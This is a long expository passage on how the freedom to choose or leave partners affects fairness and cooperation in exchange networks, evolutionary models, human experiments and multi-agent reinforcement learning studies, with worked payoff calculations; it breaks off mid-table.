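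A simple process could produce this result. Suppose a deal with the central person is worth 100 and a deal between any two of the three others is worth 40. At first, the central person splits 100 equally with one of them, and the other two get 20 each from their own deal. One of those two then offers to deal with the central person for 45 next time. Whoever loses the central person's business then offers to accept 40. The offers can keep falling until they are only a little above 20, which leaves the central person with almost 80. Each person needs to know only which offers succeeded.

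*Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* tested the assumption behind this kind of process, that people who are always included in deals raise their demands and people who are always left out lower them. Data from five networks generally supported the assumption, but the two responses weren't equally strong, and they depended on experience and on the type of network. Reinforcement learners also adjust their behaviour according to past rewards, so they too could come to use an advantage that nothing in their program represents.

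Later researchers tried to predict the exact division. Equi-dependence theory, for example, predicts that two partners settle where each is equally dependent on the other. In the division of 100, that means 80 for A and 20 for B, since A would lose 80 − 60 = 20 by leaving and B would lose 20 − 0 = 20. Neuhofer and colleagues report that people in strong positions did earn more than people in weak ones, as the theory predicts. But when other researchers compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, equi-dependence theory ranked ninth. The evidence that a strong position brings an advantage is therefore much better than the evidence that this theory correctly predicts its size.

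Weak partners did much better when they could act together. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Cook and Gillmore in which two weak people could form a coalition against a stronger one. Coalitions formed more often when the imbalance was greater, and split the profits almost equally with the strong person. Emerson had proposed coalitions as one remedy. They remove the strong person's main advantage, the ability to turn to one weak partner when the other refuses.

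### Fairness and commitment

The people in Cook and Emerson's experiment didn't use all the power their positions gave them. Concerns about equity held them back, and so did the commitments that developed between partners, because someone who keeps returning to the same partner gives up the chance to play several partners off against each other. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments to their partners than men did.

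Commitment may give the least protection to the weaker partner in an unequal relationship, who needs it most. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, argued that repeated successful exchanges make people feel good, and that the partners then come to see their relationship as worth keeping. In three laboratory experiments that supported the theory, commitment led people to stay despite attractive alternatives and to give each other small gifts. But the theory predicts more commitment when the partners have equal power and when both depend heavily on each other. *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* (1998) found that this emotional process produced cohesion between two people when their power was equal, but not when it was unequal. A shared group identity reduced how much central people exploited those on the edge of the network, although it didn't bring individual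 pairs closer together.

The form of exchange could also affect how much people use their power. In negotiated exchange, both sides agree on binding terms before anything changes hands. In reciprocal exchange, which is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one person does something for another without knowing whether the favour will be returned. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people with better alternatives would use their power less in reciprocal exchange, and a laboratory experiment partly supported its specific predictions. Results from bargaining networks may therefore overstate how much people with better alternatives would take in a social dilemma.

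These limits come from people's feelings and sense of fairness. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for its own points has neither built in, though it may still learn to stay with a partner if leaving loses it points or new partners are unreliable. A language model may have learned ideas about fairness from human writing, and its instructions may encourage it to act on them or discourage it from doing so.

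### When partner choice makes divisions fair

In a 2011 model by Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard of how fairness could evolve, the freedom to change partners produces fairness even among selfish individuals. In each interaction, one individual is randomly made dominant and proposes how to divide a resource. The other can accept or look for a new partner.

Suppose that the resource is worth 100 and that dominant individuals usually offer s. An individual who looks for a new partner has an even chance of being dominant and keeping 100 − s, and an even chance of being subordinate and getting s. The expected payoff is

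½ × (100 − s) + ½ × s = 50

A subordinate can expect 50 points from a new partner, whatever the usual offer is. If it loses nothing by finding one, it should refuse anything below 50, and dominant individuals have to share equally. If it loses 4 points, it should accept 46. Dominance brings very little in this model because a subordinate may be dominant in a later interaction, so both individuals can expect the same payoff if they leave.

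The argument fails if the roles are permanent, because being free to leave is of little use when every other partner makes the same poor offer. Someone who is always subordinate can expect only the usual offer from the next partner, minus what they lose by moving. If the usual offer is 50 and they lose 4 by moving, they should accept 46. Once everybody offers 46, they should accept 42, and then 38. Nothing in the model stops the decline until the subordinate would do just as well alone.

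Competition can stop the decline if dominant individuals are short of partners and have to advertise their offers. They will then outbid each other, much as Noë and Hammerstein's birds grow longer tails to get access to a nest. Subordinates therefore do better the scarcer they are. DeScioli (2013) objected that if partner choice explains fairness, people should judge fairness by supply and demand, but they often consider competitive market prices unfair. Partner choice might therefore explain why some divisions are equal but not why people object to unequal ones.

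Permanently weak individuals can also improve their position if they can work with each other. If any two individuals can produce 100 together, two weak ones can split it equally, so neither has to accept much less than 50 from a strong partner. If two weak ones can produce only 40, each can expect just 20 from the other, and a strong partner whom everyone wants can offer little more than that. So in experiments on social dilemmas with unequal partners, it matters whether the weaker ones are merely easier to replace or also less productive together.

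## The view that exit helps free riders move on

A defector who leaves right after cheating a partner escapes punishment and can cheat somebody else. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) reviews two biological models of this strategy. Dugatkin and Wilson (1991) called their roaming defector Rover, and Enquist and Leimar (1993) called theirs Free Rider. Free Rider always defects and leaves any partner who stops cooperating. Its victims play Tit-for-Tat, so they would retaliate if it stayed.

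Only the defectors move in these models. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations* (Ferrière and Michod, 1996) describes the Tit-for-Tat players as sedentary and the roaming defectors as very efficient at exploiting clusters of naive cooperators.

### How long a defector can afford to search

Suppose that a defector earns 5 points from each new cooperator, leaves at once, and then searches for s rounds while earning nothing. One game and one search together take 1 + s rounds, so the defector averages

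5/(1 + s) points per round

A player in a steady cooperative partnership earns 3 per round. The defector does better only if its average search time, s, is less than two thirds of a round, so it must play in more than three out of five rounds. If a search takes one round on average, the defector earns 2.5 per round, less than it would have earned by staying and cooperating.

This assumes that every new partner cooperates. If only a share p of strangers cooperate, each encounter yields 4p + 1 points on average, as in the worked model of sorting, so roaming earns fewer points.

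| Average search | Defector's points per round if all strangers cooperate | Share of strangers who must cooperate for roaming to earn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 50% |
| ¼ round | 4.00 | 69% |
| ½ round | 3.33 | 88% |
| 1 round | 2.50 | Impossible |

Roaming defectors lower this share as they become more common. In the stable mixture worked out earlier, cooperators made up only 40% of the players looking for a partner. The search-time condition therefore predicts whether the first few defectors can get into a cooperative population, but not how many there will be in the end.

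Cooperators have to search too, because their partnerships eventually end. If a partnership lasts L rounds on average, a cooperator among other cooperators averages 3L/(L + s) points per round. This is more than a lone defector's 5/(1 + s) if

L > 5s/(3s − 2)

provided that s is above two thirds. Partnerships must last more than 5 rounds if a search takes one round, and more than 2.5 if it takes two. If s is two thirds or less, no partnership is long enough to keep defectors out. Enquist and Leimar's condition has the same form. Brembs illustrates it with payoffs of 2 for defecting on a cooperator and 1 for mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then safe only if a search takes longer than one round and partnerships last more than two, and considerably longer than two if searches are short.

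Long partnerships also make victims harder to find. Brembs explains that when cooperating pairs split up often, more single players are looking for a partner, so a defector can find one sooner. A large population helps the defector too, because more players haven't met it yet. In Dugatkin and Wilson's model, Rover exploits cooperators in a patchy environment, and its success depends on how long searches take. Tit-for-Tat is safe if search time is above an upper threshold, Rover takes over completely if it is below a lower one, and the two coexist in between.

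Ferrière and Michod got a different result when they let both cooperators and defectors move. Their players drift at random along a line, and two neighbours play again if both survive and end up in the same place. A small cluster of Tit-for-Tat players could spread through a population of defectors only if the defectors were mobile enough and the Tit-for-Tat players were about as mobile or somewhat more so. Because the players move at random instead of running away after a defection, the result is limited evidence about hit-and-run cheating. But it suggests that the earlier models made mobility look worse for cooperation by keeping the cooperators still.

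### Making it harder to move on

The most direct remedy is to slow the search for new partners. Brembs suggests that distrust of strangers or initiation rites could do this. But honest players who have lost a partner must wait as well. If partnerships last 10 rounds on average, a search of just over 0.8 rounds is enough to deter a lone defector, but it reduces what cooperators earn from 3 points a round to about 2.78.

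Moving costs can also keep cooperators in place while defectors go on moving. *The impact of mobility costs on cooperation and welfare* models agents who suffer from pollution, which cooperators clean up around them. With two agents, a defector moved much further than a cooperator and kept moving at costs that stopped the cooperator. Only very high costs stopped both. The defector has more to gain from moving in that model because it needs a cooperator nearby to clean up.

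Another remedy is to exchange less at a time. Suppose a search takes half as long as a round, so that roaming earns 3.33 points per round. If the players split each round into two half-sized ones, the search takes as long as one of the new rounds. A defector now earns only 2.5 points from each partner and spends as long searching as playing, so it averages 2.5 points per original round, while cooperators still earn 3. Some seabasses may do something like this. Each fish produces both eggs and sperm, and eggs probably take more resources to make, so a fish could gain by fertilising its partner's eggs and leaving without offering its own. Brembs describes how the fish divide their eggs into parcels and take turns offering them, which leaves little to gain from cheating on any one parcel. But parcelling may have begun because a fish that held back some of its eggs could use them to get further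 matings.

Records can follow a defector to its next partner. Suppose that finding a partner takes no time, and that a share r of strangers know the defector's record and defect against it. The defector then averages 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r points per round, which falls below 3 once more than half of strangers know. If each search takes half a round, the average falls below 3 once more than one stranger in eight knows, so even patchy records can deter defection when moving is slow.

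Brembs describes Observer Tit-for-Tat, a strategy Pollock and Dugatkin proposed in 1992 that uses such information. It plays like ordinary Tit-for-Tat, except that it starts by defecting if it has seen its new partner defect on someone else. It did better than ordinary Tit-for-Tat only when repeated meetings were fairly unlikely and defectors were common. Otherwise, players had enough chances to punish defectors themselves. In a population that also contained Rovers, the observers made Rovers rarer but couldn't eliminate them. A record can also mislead, because an onlooker who sees an observer punish a known cheat, but doesn't know the cheat's past, may take the observer for a defector.

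### Starting with little trust

Players who know nothing about strangers can still protect themselves by cooperating only after a partner has stayed for a while. Graser and colleagues draw on a result by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) about partnerships that either side can end. Cooperation can't last if it starts in the first round, but it can be stable after a long enough period of mutual defection. Economists call this period the trust-building phase, and partners build trust during it by staying together although they are earning little.

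The necessary length depends on the payoffs. Suppose that everyone defects for the first two rounds with a new partner and then cooperates, that a pair has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round, and that finding a partner takes no time. A cheat could sit through the two rounds, defect when its partner starts to cooperate, and leave. The partnership reaches the third round with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the cheat's average partnership gives

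points = 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95

rounds = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

or about 2.20 points per round. An honest player's partnership lasts 10 rounds on average and earns 26.2 points, or 2.62 per round.

| Rounds of defection at the start | Honest player's points per round | Cheat's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.20 |

It takes two rounds of defection to make this kind of cheating unprofitable, since one isn't quite enough. The delay makes moving on less rewarding for a cheat, who has to go through it again with every new victim. It also means that honest players earn about an eighth less than they would if they could trust strangers immediately.

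The example also shows that a cooperator who leaves a defector protects itself but can harm others by freeing the defector to exploit them. Suppose a simpler defector never chooses to leave. If its partners stay and defect against it for as long as the pair lasts, it averages 1.32 points a round. If they leave after its first defection against a cooperator, it moves on to new victims and averages 2.20. Graser and colleagues found the same difference in their model when defectors were rare. Staying to punish wouldn't help against a defector who is going to leave anyway.

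Distrust can also arise because some people can't be trusted. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) studies a community where players meet at random, know nothing about each other's past and choose whether to continue the relationship. Some players are short-sighted, while the others care enough about the future to cooperate under the right conditions. In Ray's summary, relationships begin with a testing phase and become cooperative if the test succeeds.

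Short-sighted players make this cooperation possible because they make it hard to replace a good partner. If three strangers out of four are short-sighted, a patient player who leaves a good partner can expect three failed attempts before finding another patient one. If only one in ten is short-sighted, the first attempt will usually succeed, so a player who cheats and leaves loses much less. By this reasoning, a community could become less cooperative if a larger share of its members were patient. Ghosh and Ray found that raising the share of patient players affects cooperation very differently from making the existing patient players more patient.

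### Who followed whom in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment

Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, tested how people behave when they can move between public goods groups. They divided 90 students at the University of Karlsruhe into ten populations of nine, each of which played 30 rounds. Each population started in three random groups of three. Before each later round, players could stay, join another group or found a new one. Moving cost 5 units, and groups couldn't turn anyone away. Players could see the size and average contribution of every group in earlier rounds but couldn't identify individuals, so a free rider could join a new group without its members knowing their record.

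In each round, every player had 10 tokens. A token was worth 1 unit to a player who kept it. A contributed token paid a smaller amount to every member of the group, including the contributor:

| Group size | Each member's return per token | Whole group's return per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

A purely selfish player should contribute nothing and never move, but all nine players would earn the most by forming one group and contributing everything. Each would then earn 30 units a round instead of 10.

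Cooperative groups were attractive to free riders. Three players who contribute everything earn 18 units each. If a free rider joins them, the return per token drops to 0.55 and they earn 16.5 each. The free rider also keeps its own 10 tokens, so it earns 21.5 in the first round, after the moving fee, and 26.5 in later rounds if the others keep contributing. If it had contributed everything, all four would have earned 22 before the fee.

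The students contributed 5.17 tokens on average, and contributions declined slightly over time. They moved often, about 41 times per population, and groups kept growing and splitting. Groups with high contributions attracted new members, but then contributions fell and members left. All nine players were together in about 7 of the 30 rounds.

More and less cooperative players moved about equally often, but at different points in this cycle. Players who contributed more over the whole experiment tended to leave larger groups (a rank correlation of 0.42) and join smaller ones (−0.39). High contributors tended to leave a growing group early and join or start a small one. Low contributors tended to arrive after the new group had grown, and usually gave less than its members had been giving. Ehrhart and Keser concluded that cooperators kept moving to get away from free riders, who kept following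 them.

Running away from free riders was expensive. Players founded 32 new groups, and in 21 of these the founder contributed all 10 tokens while still alone. This returned only 7 units, which left the founder with 2 units for the round after the moving fee. Ehrhart and Keser interpret the full contribution as a signal to other cooperators, but free riders could see it too.

In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki found a similar chase in computer simulations. The cooperativeness and mobility of players on a grid both evolved, and cooperation survived while the chase went on. People in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* behaved somewhat differently. Cooperators moved more than defectors overall, because defectors were satisfied with fewer cooperating neighbours. Defectors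 moved more often only when few other defectors were around, and seemed to be looking for cooperators to exploit.

There is also some evidence of hit-and-run behaviour between pairs. In *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011), defectors very often didn't propose another game to a cooperator they had just exploited. They may have planned to move on or expected a refusal. Cooperators rarely proposed another game to a partner who had defected, at least in the first several rounds.

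Ehrhart and Keser had no comparison group of players who couldn't move, so their experiment can't show whether the chase raised or lowered cooperation. *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment* (Kobayashi, 2014) included such a group. Its 168 participants either couldn't move, could move at a high cost, or could move at a low cost. Easier movement made cooperative groups more likely to grow and sped up the cycle, but cooperation was about the same in all three conditions. Kobayashi suggests, but didn't test, letting people move freely at first so that cooperators can get away, then restricting movement to keep free riders out.

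## Whether reinforcement learners discover sorting

In the evolutionary models of sorting, players inherit their strategies, whereas reinforcement learners must learn both how to play and whom to stay with from the points they earn. In most of the experiments below, learners discover some form of sorting. But defectors also earn more with cooperative partners, and learners often use partner choice to find cooperators to exploit before they use it to cooperate.

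Four experiments differ in how they let learners choose or leave partners. Anastassacos and colleagues let agents pick their partners, while Leung and Turrini only let them leave. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) studied two agents who could break off contact but had nobody else to play with. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*) put a thousand agents in a network and let them replace their neighbours.

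All four use versions of Q-learning. The agents learned only from their own points in the game, without the added reward for equal outcomes that some researchers use to make learners more cooperative. The table lists the payoffs for mutual cooperation, defecting on a cooperator, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector, in that order.

| Study | Agents | Payoffs | Freedom | What follows a split |
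|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 20 | 3, 4, 1, 0 | Pick anyone, who can't refuse | Everyone picks again each round |
| Leung and Turrini | 20 | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Either partner can leave | Both get a random free partner at once |
| Ueshima and colleagues | 2 | 1, 2, 0, −1 | Either can disconnect, both must agree to reconnect | No game and 0 points |
| Leung and colleagues | 1,000 | 1, 2, 0, −1 in the hardest case | Either neighbour can cut the link | One of the two gets a random new neighbour |

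### Picking cooperators in order to exploit them

In each round of Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, every agent saw all the other agents' latest moves and picked a partner to play once. Each agent used one neural network for picking partners and another for playing. When playing, an agent saw only its partner's latest move, so it had just four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move (Tit-for-Tat), or do the opposite. Tit-for-Tat here also punishes defections against third parties, which it doesn't do between two fixed partners.

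When the program paired agents at random, they soon learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. When they could choose their partners, they eventually learned to cooperate, but only after a long period of defection. For about the first 2,500 episodes, the agents chose badly, so a record of cooperation brought no benefit and nearly all of them defected. They then got better at finding partners who had just cooperated, but they defected against those partners, and exploitation rose steeply.

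From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to retaliate against partners who had defected before, and exploitation fell. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome around episode 10,000, when 90% of the agents picked as partners had cooperated in their latest game. After 15,000 episodes, most agents played Tit-for-Tat and a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

Partner choice thus helped defectors first. A cooperative partner is worth 4 points instead of 1 to a defector, and 3 instead of 0 to a cooperator, so everyone should pick cooperators, and the cooperators couldn't refuse. The defectors' problem was that some of the agents they picked would retaliate. Suppose that a share t of the agents who have just cooperated play Tit-for-Tat and the rest always cooperate. A known defector who picks one of them and defects again earns on average

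4 × (1 − t) + 1 × t = 4 − 3t

An agent with a record of cooperation earns 3 by choosing an apparent cooperator and cooperating. Defecting therefore earns less than cooperating when more than a third of the apparent cooperators are retaliators.

An agent that has just punished a defector looks like a defector itself, so others are less likely to pick it in the next round. Midway through training, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, because their records showed no defections while other agents did the punishing. Most agents still came to play Tit-for-Tat, and Anastassacos and colleagues think cooperation would not have emerged without the agents that did.

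The outcome also depended on how often agents chose moves at random, which was 5% of the time when playing. More random moves sped up the transition but led to less cooperation at the end. With too few, the agents failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### How much agents should know about each other

Agents in this experiment had an accurate public record of everyone's latest move. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung and colleagues gave 30 agents only their own memories, and mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when agents also learned about partner choice from games in which another agent had picked them.

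These agents kept returning to the same few partners, picking an average of 1.5 different ones per episode. At the peak, each unconditional cooperator was picked by an average of about 18 different agents per episode, and the population ended up mostly defectors. Cooperation didn't require a complete public record, though. When agents could use the record with a probability of 30%, mutual cooperation settled at around 85%.

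More information can also help defectors. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) partly replicated the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, who included Hailes and Musolesi. They used 32 agents, different payoffs and a different partner-selection algorithm. They also removed the original selection network's implicit ability to tell agents apart. Cooperation still emerged, so it doesn't depend on those details.

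When agents saw only one past move, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds. When they saw the last five or ten moves, it peaked only after about 100,000, although the final level wasn't significantly different. With a longer record, defectors could pick out the cooperators who wouldn't retaliate, because Tit-for-Tat agents have some defections in their past while unconditional cooperators have almost none. When one victim learned to retaliate, the defectors moved on to another. Cooperation spread steadily only after most victims had learned to retaliate.

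Son and colleagues also told agents exactly whom they were playing. With this information and one past move, mutual cooperation ended below 30%. With five or ten past moves, it ended above 50% and no longer clearly differed from the level among agents who didn't know their partner's identity.

Their explanation is that knowing identities makes a defector's task easier than a cooperator's. Nobody picks a defector, so it plays only with the agent it has picked and needs to learn only to defect against that agent. Several defectors may pick the same cooperator, which must learn to retaliate against each of them separately. A longer record lets the cooperator learn a general response to partners who defect.

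Besides helping agents avoid defectors, partner choice may sustain cooperation by narrowing the range of opponents each agent meets. Son and colleagues attribute part of its benefit to this narrowing. In further experiments, they paired agents at random with their neighbours in a network. Most populations ended in complete mutual defection when more than a fifth of all possible links existed, while sparser networks kept more cooperation. An agent with few neighbours meets the same ones repeatedly, which gives retaliation time to work.

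### Learning to leave before learning to cooperate

An agent that can only leave its partner has less control than one that can choose a partner, because it has to take whoever comes next. Leung and Turrini found that the option to leave was still enough for most agents to learn to cooperate. When the program re-paired agents at random every round, defection took over. When agents could decide whether to stay, nearly 80% cooperated by episode 100,000, and the rate levelled off at about 85% in longer runs.

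The agents learned when to leave long before they learned to cooperate. In the first 500 episodes they learned to defect, and most either left every partner or left only defectors. By episode 3,000, many had found it better to stay, either with everyone or only with cooperators, but defection was still the norm. Mutual cooperation didn't overtake mutual defection until about episode 20,000.

Out-for-Tat is easy to learn because it also suits defectors. Suppose a defector's partner has just defected and will defect again. Staying earns the defector 1 point, while a new partner brings 5 if it cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, and leaving carries no penalty. If its partner cooperates, the defector earns 5 and should stay while that continues. An agent can therefore learn to leave defectors and stay with cooperators without cooperating itself, so finding this rule in a trained agent is little evidence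 of how it will treat its partners.

But the rule changes which behavior earns more points once many agents follow it. A defector then gets only one round with most cooperators, while two cooperators who stay together for a whole episode earn 3 × 20 = 60 points each. In one run that Leung and Turrini examined closely, a few pairs were already earning this by episode 100. Such pairs survived while defection dominated the rest of the population, and by the end only two of the 20 agents were defectors.

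Late in training, defectors made most of the decisions to leave, as the sorting view predicts. Counting departures would therefore have mostly measured defectors moving on rather than cooperators protecting themselves.

Leung and Turrini also ran a version in which the program enforced Out-for-Tat. More than 80% of agents ended up cooperating, about as many as when they had to discover the rule, but mutual defection declined sooner. When agents had to learn the rule, some never adopted it and stayed with every partner, though they could still punish defectors by playing Tit-for-Tat.

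The designers helped in less obvious ways too. Their agents chose between actions with probabilities that depended on how far apart the estimated rewards were:

probability of action 1 = e^Q₁ / (e^Q₁ + e^Q₂)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimates for the two actions. The agent takes the better action 73% of the time if they differ by 1 point, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 5. Agents therefore experiment often while they are unsure and rarely once a good partnership has made the difference clear. Leung and Turrini warn that agents who keep making random moves at a fixed rate might not form such stable pairs.

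Agents can also learn to cooperate without seeing a new partner's last move. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) reports that the agents in *Defection at First Sight* lacked this information but still adopted Out-for-Tat to avoid exploitation, and that cooperation emerged. Seeing a partner's history therefore seems to matter less when agents can stay with a good partner than when they pick a new one every round.

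### Two agents with nobody else to play with

Ueshima and colleagues found the opposite order, with cooperation coming first and the leaving rule second. Their two agents played 200,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Each agent saw both players' previous moves and whether they had been connected. Before each round, both agents chose whether to connect, and they played only if both did. Ueshima and colleagues define ostracism as connecting with a cooperator and disconnecting from a defector, which is essentially Out-for-Tat without a new partner.

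To find out which parts of the behaviour depended on which others, they sometimes fixed one agent's way of playing or its rule for connecting and let the agents learn everything else. They repeated each condition 15 times.

| What the designers fixed in one agent | Agents always connected | Agents can disconnect before every round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |
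| It always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips, then recovers |
| It plays Tit-for-Tat | Cooperation in most runs | Cooperation sooner, and it lasts |
| It ostracises defectors | Doesn't apply | No lasting cooperation |

The option to disconnect made the most difference to the agent that always cooperated. When this agent could not disconnect, its partner learned to exploit it. Given the option, the cooperator learned to connect in 63% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 40% after its partner had defected. When it could change the connection only every second round, these rates were 33% and 29%, and cooperation collapsed.

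The 63% and 40% rates alone would not deter a selfish partner. A partner that always wanted to connect would average 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points a round by defecting and only 0.63 by cooperating. The rates are averages, so they probably combine runs where the cooperator became strict with runs where it never did.

Fixing the ostracism rule failed because leaving was no threat. Two defectors earn 0 whether or not they play, so neither loses anything if the other disconnects. Disconnecting hurts only a partner who would have gained by staying connected, which requires one of the two to already be cooperating at least some of the time.

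The difference in outside options probably explains why Leung and Turrini's agents could learn to leave defectors before they learned to cooperate. In a population, a defector that leaves another defector may meet a cooperator next, so leaving is worth learning. With only two agents, there is no better partner to find, so an agent has a reason to disconnect only if its partner would otherwise exploit it.

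Ueshima and colleagues also tested whether the option to disconnect was useful by itself, by making the agents connect at random instead of learning when to connect. The two agents then played only a quarter of the time and developed almost no cooperation, even when one of them played Tit-for-Tat, which usually produced cooperation when there was no exit option. Random use of the option was worse than not having it because the agents missed games in which they could have learned to cooperate.

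### What loyalty means

In the network experiment by Leung and colleagues, "loyalty" means staying with a partner whatever it does. An agent counts as loyal if it has learned a higher value estimate for keeping a link than for cutting it, whether the neighbour cooperates or defects.

These agents learned only whether to keep or cut their links. Each agent had about 30 neighbours on average and either cooperated with all of them or defected against all of them. Occasionally it compared its total points with a neighbour's and might copy that neighbour's behaviour, which was more likely if the neighbour was doing better. The experimenters varied how many link decisions the agents made per opportunity to copy.

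More than 90% of agents learned the sorting rule Out-for-Tat in the first fifth of the simulation, even in runs that ended in defection. Cooperation took over only if agents could change their links quickly enough relative to how often they copied each other. Otherwise, defection spread by imitation before cooperators could leave the defectors, and some agents then switched from Out-for-Tat to always staying.

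Leung and colleagues describe always staying as the main obstacle to full cooperation. They explain its persistence by the risk that an agent who leaves one defector will only get another. The payoffs suggest that the risk is small. Suppose that a share q of the population cooperates. A defector who keeps a defecting neighbour gets 0. If it cuts the link, it has an even chance of being the one who gets a new neighbour, who is worth 2 points if cooperative and 0 if not:

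½ × (2 × q + 0 × (1 − q)) = q

Leaving is never worse than staying for this defector, but the advantage shrinks as cooperators die out, until the two estimates are almost equal and chance can decide which is higher. A cooperator has a much clearer reason to leave, because it loses 1 point by staying with a defector and half a point on average by leaving, even if everyone else defects. On this reading, agents stay because defection has taken over, not the other way around. Leung and colleagues also conclude that the leaving rule and cooperation develop together, and that neither simply causes the other.

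They tested how having to learn Out-for-Tat affected cooperation by giving the rule to all agents from the start. Cooperation then needed fewer link changes than when agents had to discover the rule, and the gap was larger when agents had more neighbours. But when link changes were extremely frequent, cooperation fell again. By then everyone had cut off the defectors, leaving some of them in isolated pairs. The program didn't let an agent cut its last link, so these pairs couldn't separate, and neither member had a cooperative neighbour to copy, which was the only way it could have become a cooperator.

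Always staying is linked to defection in some games but not all. In the snowdrift game, cooperating with a defector pays more than mutual defection. In the most extreme version tested, a cooperator earned 1 point from any neighbour, so it had no reason to leave a defector. Staying became common, and about 80% of agents still cooperated.

The agents in this experiment learned which partners to choose but copied their way of playing. Leung and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder to maintain if agents also learned how to play, since a defector in a network can exploit many neighbours at once. In a later network study by Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025), which Russell and colleagues cite, agents learned both and cooperation emerged.

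### Why the learners have to differ

A mathematical model by Russell and colleagues helps explain why the same leaving rule works in some populations and fails in others. Each agent cooperates with some probability, whatever its partner has done, and gradually shifts this probability in the direction that has brought more reward. The program imposes the leaving rule. A cooperative partner is worth b points, and defecting always earns c points more than cooperating.

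In the shortest case, an episode has two rounds, and partners stay together only if both cooperate in the first. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner for the second. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and a partner who has just cooperated is likely to be more cooperative than average.

Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A stranger cooperates with probability 0.5. A partner who has just cooperated belongs to the cooperative half with probability 0.9, so it will cooperate again with probability

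0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An agent that cooperates in the first round has an even chance of keeping such a partner. Its next partner therefore cooperates with probability 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66, compared with 0.5 if it had defected. The gain of 0.16 is exactly the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ. Since cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, the overall push towards cooperation is

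b × variance − 2c

With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values in Russell and colleagues' simulations, this is 3 × 0.16 − 0.2 = 0.28, so the agents become more cooperative. If every agent cooperated half the time, the variance would be 0 and the result would be −0.2, because a partner who had just cooperated would be no more likely than a stranger to cooperate next. Longer episodes increase the benefit. If partners always stay or always separate, the variance doesn't help cooperation, and the population moves towards universal defection.

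Russell and colleagues found that cooperation can begin among learners who all start out the same, because chance can create the necessary differences between them. In simulations with 1,000 agents who all began by cooperating half the time, a group of cooperators formed under Out-for-Tat if the learning rate was high enough. Each agent then reacted strongly to its own good or bad luck, so the agents' behavior diverged. With a low learning rate, the agents stayed too similar for such a group to form.

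The simulated dilemma was mild, since an agent gained only 0.1 points by defecting, compared with 2 points in Leung and Turrini's game when the partner cooperates. The model's agents also can't retaliate, because they don't respond to what their partners do. The model therefore can't explain Tit-for-Tat's role in the other experiments, but it shows that sorting can favour cooperation without retaliation.

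In the model, the reverse of Out-for-Tat creates exactly the same push towards cooperation over two rounds. Under this rule, partners stay together only if both defect, so defectors get stuck with each other while everyone else keeps changing partners. Selfish agents are unlikely to discover it, because it means leaving partners who cooperate. Leung and colleagues' agents, playing the prisoner's dilemma on a network, learned only Out-for-Tat and always staying.

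## Whom self-interested learners choose in mixed populations

Selfish and cooperative agents both do better with a cooperative partner. In Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, agents learned to pick cooperators well before they stopped exploiting them. How often agents pick cooperators therefore doesn't indicate whether they select them to cooperate with or to exploit.

Suppose that 100 agents each pick one partner per round, that nobody can refuse, and that everyone picks a cooperator. The choices look the same whether most of the agents are cooperators or defectors, but the results are very different:

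| | 90 cooperators, 10 defectors | 10 cooperators, 90 defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Picks that go to cooperators | 100% | 100% |
| Picks that end in exploitation | 10% | 90% |
| Share of a cooperator's games that are with cooperators | 95% | 18% |
| Share of a defector's games that are with cooperators | 100% | 100% |

Graser and colleagues measure sorting as a cooperator's chance of playing with a cooperator minus a defector's chance of doing so. This value is −0.05 for the first population and −0.82 for the second. When everyone prefers cooperators and nobody can refuse, sorting is negative because defectors meet only cooperators, while cooperators also have to play with the defectors who pick them.

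How often agents choose cooperators also depends on how common cooperators are. In the first population, agents who picked at random would choose a cooperator about 90% of the time without having learned anything.

### What choosers do next

To tell sorting from exploitation, experimenters also need to measure how agents treat the partners they have chosen. Even then, an agent may cooperate only because its partner would retaliate. In the game used by Son and colleagues, mutual cooperation pays 0.2, defecting on a cooperator 0.3, mutual defection −0.2 and cooperating with a defector −0.3. Each round counts 1% less than the one before. An agent that kept the same partner forever would earn these totals:

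| | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always cooperates | 20 | 20 |
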